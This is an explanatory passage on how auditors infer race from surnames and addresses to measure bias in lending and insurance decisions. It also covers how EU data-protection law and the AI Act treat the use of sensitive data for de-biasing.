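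The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. This isn't quite true, since relatives with the same surname often live near one another.

An auditor can assign people to groups with a cut-off, for example by counting everyone with a probability above 50% as Black, or use the probabilities as weights, as the lending audit did. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) examines how each choice distorts the measured difference in approval rates between groups.

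In the paper's simplest example, a rich neighborhood has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and a poor neighborhood has the reverse. A lender approves everyone in the rich neighborhood and nobody in the poor one, so the true approval rates are 70% for group A and 30% for group B, a gap of 40 points. Suppose an auditor sees only addresses and assigns each person to the group that makes up more than half of their neighborhood. The auditor then counts everyone in the rich neighborhood as group A and everyone in the poor one as group B, and estimates a gap of 100 points.

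Weighting gives the correct gap of 40 points, but only because the lender treats neighbors alike. The table adds two lenders that do not. The one that favors group B also comes from Chen and colleagues. The one that favors group A is another invented example, and it approves 100% of group A and 80% of group B in the rich neighborhood, and 20% of group A and 0% of group B in the poor one.

| How the lender treats neighbors | True gap | Estimate with a cut-off | Estimate with weights |
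|---|---|---|---|
| Alike | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Favors group A | 52 points | 88 points | 35 points |
| Favors group B | 10 points | 46 points | 18 points |

The cut-off overstates the gap in every row because it counts successful members of group B as group A and unsuccessful members of group A as group B. Weighting understates the gap when the lender favors group A over group B within a neighborhood, because it gives both groups there the same approval rate.

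Chen and colleagues then guessed race from location alone for about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, for which they knew applicants' actual race. Cut-offs overstated the gaps in approval between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, and weighting understated them. Raising the cut-off from 50% to 90% increased the overstatement and left 63% of applicants unclassified.

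Their mathematics also suggests a better way to audit a blind model. Weighting by the guessed probabilities of race is accurate if, among people whose guesses are based on the same information, the decision is unrelated to race. A blind model's inputs determine its decisions, so an auditor who estimates race from all of those inputs meets this condition. The probabilities still have to be right for the people in the audit, and checking this requires real data on race.

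### Inferred race in insurance audits

Xin and colleagues report that Colorado's draft testing rules and New York's guidance, both for insurers, contemplate using inferred race. To see how this would affect an audit, they matched about 1.85 million North Carolina voters, who had reported their race, with average car insurance prices for people of their age and sex in their ZIP code. They used BIFSG to assign each voter to the most likely group.

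The method labeled 32% of Black voters as white, and 22% of the voters it labeled Black were white. By reported race, Black voters' premiums averaged $2.66 a month more than white voters'. If every voter had the average premium for their reported race, the people labeled Black would pay an average of $2.08 more than voters who reported being white, and the people labeled white would pay $0.37 more. Because the labeling errors mix the groups, the measured gap would be $1.71 instead of $2.66.

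The gap by inferred race was $3.42, larger than the true one. The mistakes in inferring race were not random. Black voters in mostly white areas were probably more likely to be labeled "white", which would leave the "Black" group with more people from areas where insurance is expensive. After controlling for age, sex and local income, poverty and unemployment, the gap by inferred race was still too large, at $2.27 instead of the $1.74 found with reported race. For Hispanic voters, the uncontrolled gap was slightly too small, at $3.32 instead of $3.55.

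The prices in this study varied only by ZIP code, age and sex, and BIFSG also uses location to infer race, so its errors had an unusually direct link to price. The distortion might be smaller with individual quotes, but an auditor still can't assume that errors in inferred race make a disparity look smaller.

### Holding sensitive data under EU law

Another obstacle, for European developers, is a lack of data on the sensitive attribute. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (Van Bekkum, 2025) gives the example of a government agency that looks for students who falsely claim to live away from home. Its model uses each student's type of education, age and distance from their parents' house. To find out whether these inputs reveal ethnicity, the agency has to check how each one correlates with ethnicity and try to predict ethnicity from all three. Both tests require knowing some students'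 ethnicity. Public statistics by postcode may not help, because students who receive grants can differ from their neighbors. The example is based on a real Dutch audit, which lacked data on ethnicity and tested for bias against groups that equality law does not protect.

Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally bans the use of data on ethnicity, religion, disability and sexual orientation. It does not list age or gender, so the ban does not prevent a developer from testing for bias by sex. One exception is explicit consent, but organizations often can't obtain legally valid consent. Another allows national or EU law to permit the use of such data for reasons of substantial public interest, if the law is proportionate and protects people's rights.

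The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, provides such a permission. As van Bekkum described the law in February 2025, Article 10(5) lets providers of high-risk AI systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. The use must be strictly necessary for that purpose, and the provider must have safeguards for the people whose data it uses. A provider is a person or organization that develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service. The permission therefore doesn't cover a company that only uses another firm's system.

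Developers still have to get the data, and Van Bekkum considers it unclear whether they will succeed. The possible ways Van Bekkum lists are asking people directly, inviting them to donate data, and inferring the attribute from other information. Inferring it would expose European audits to the same kinds of error as BISG.
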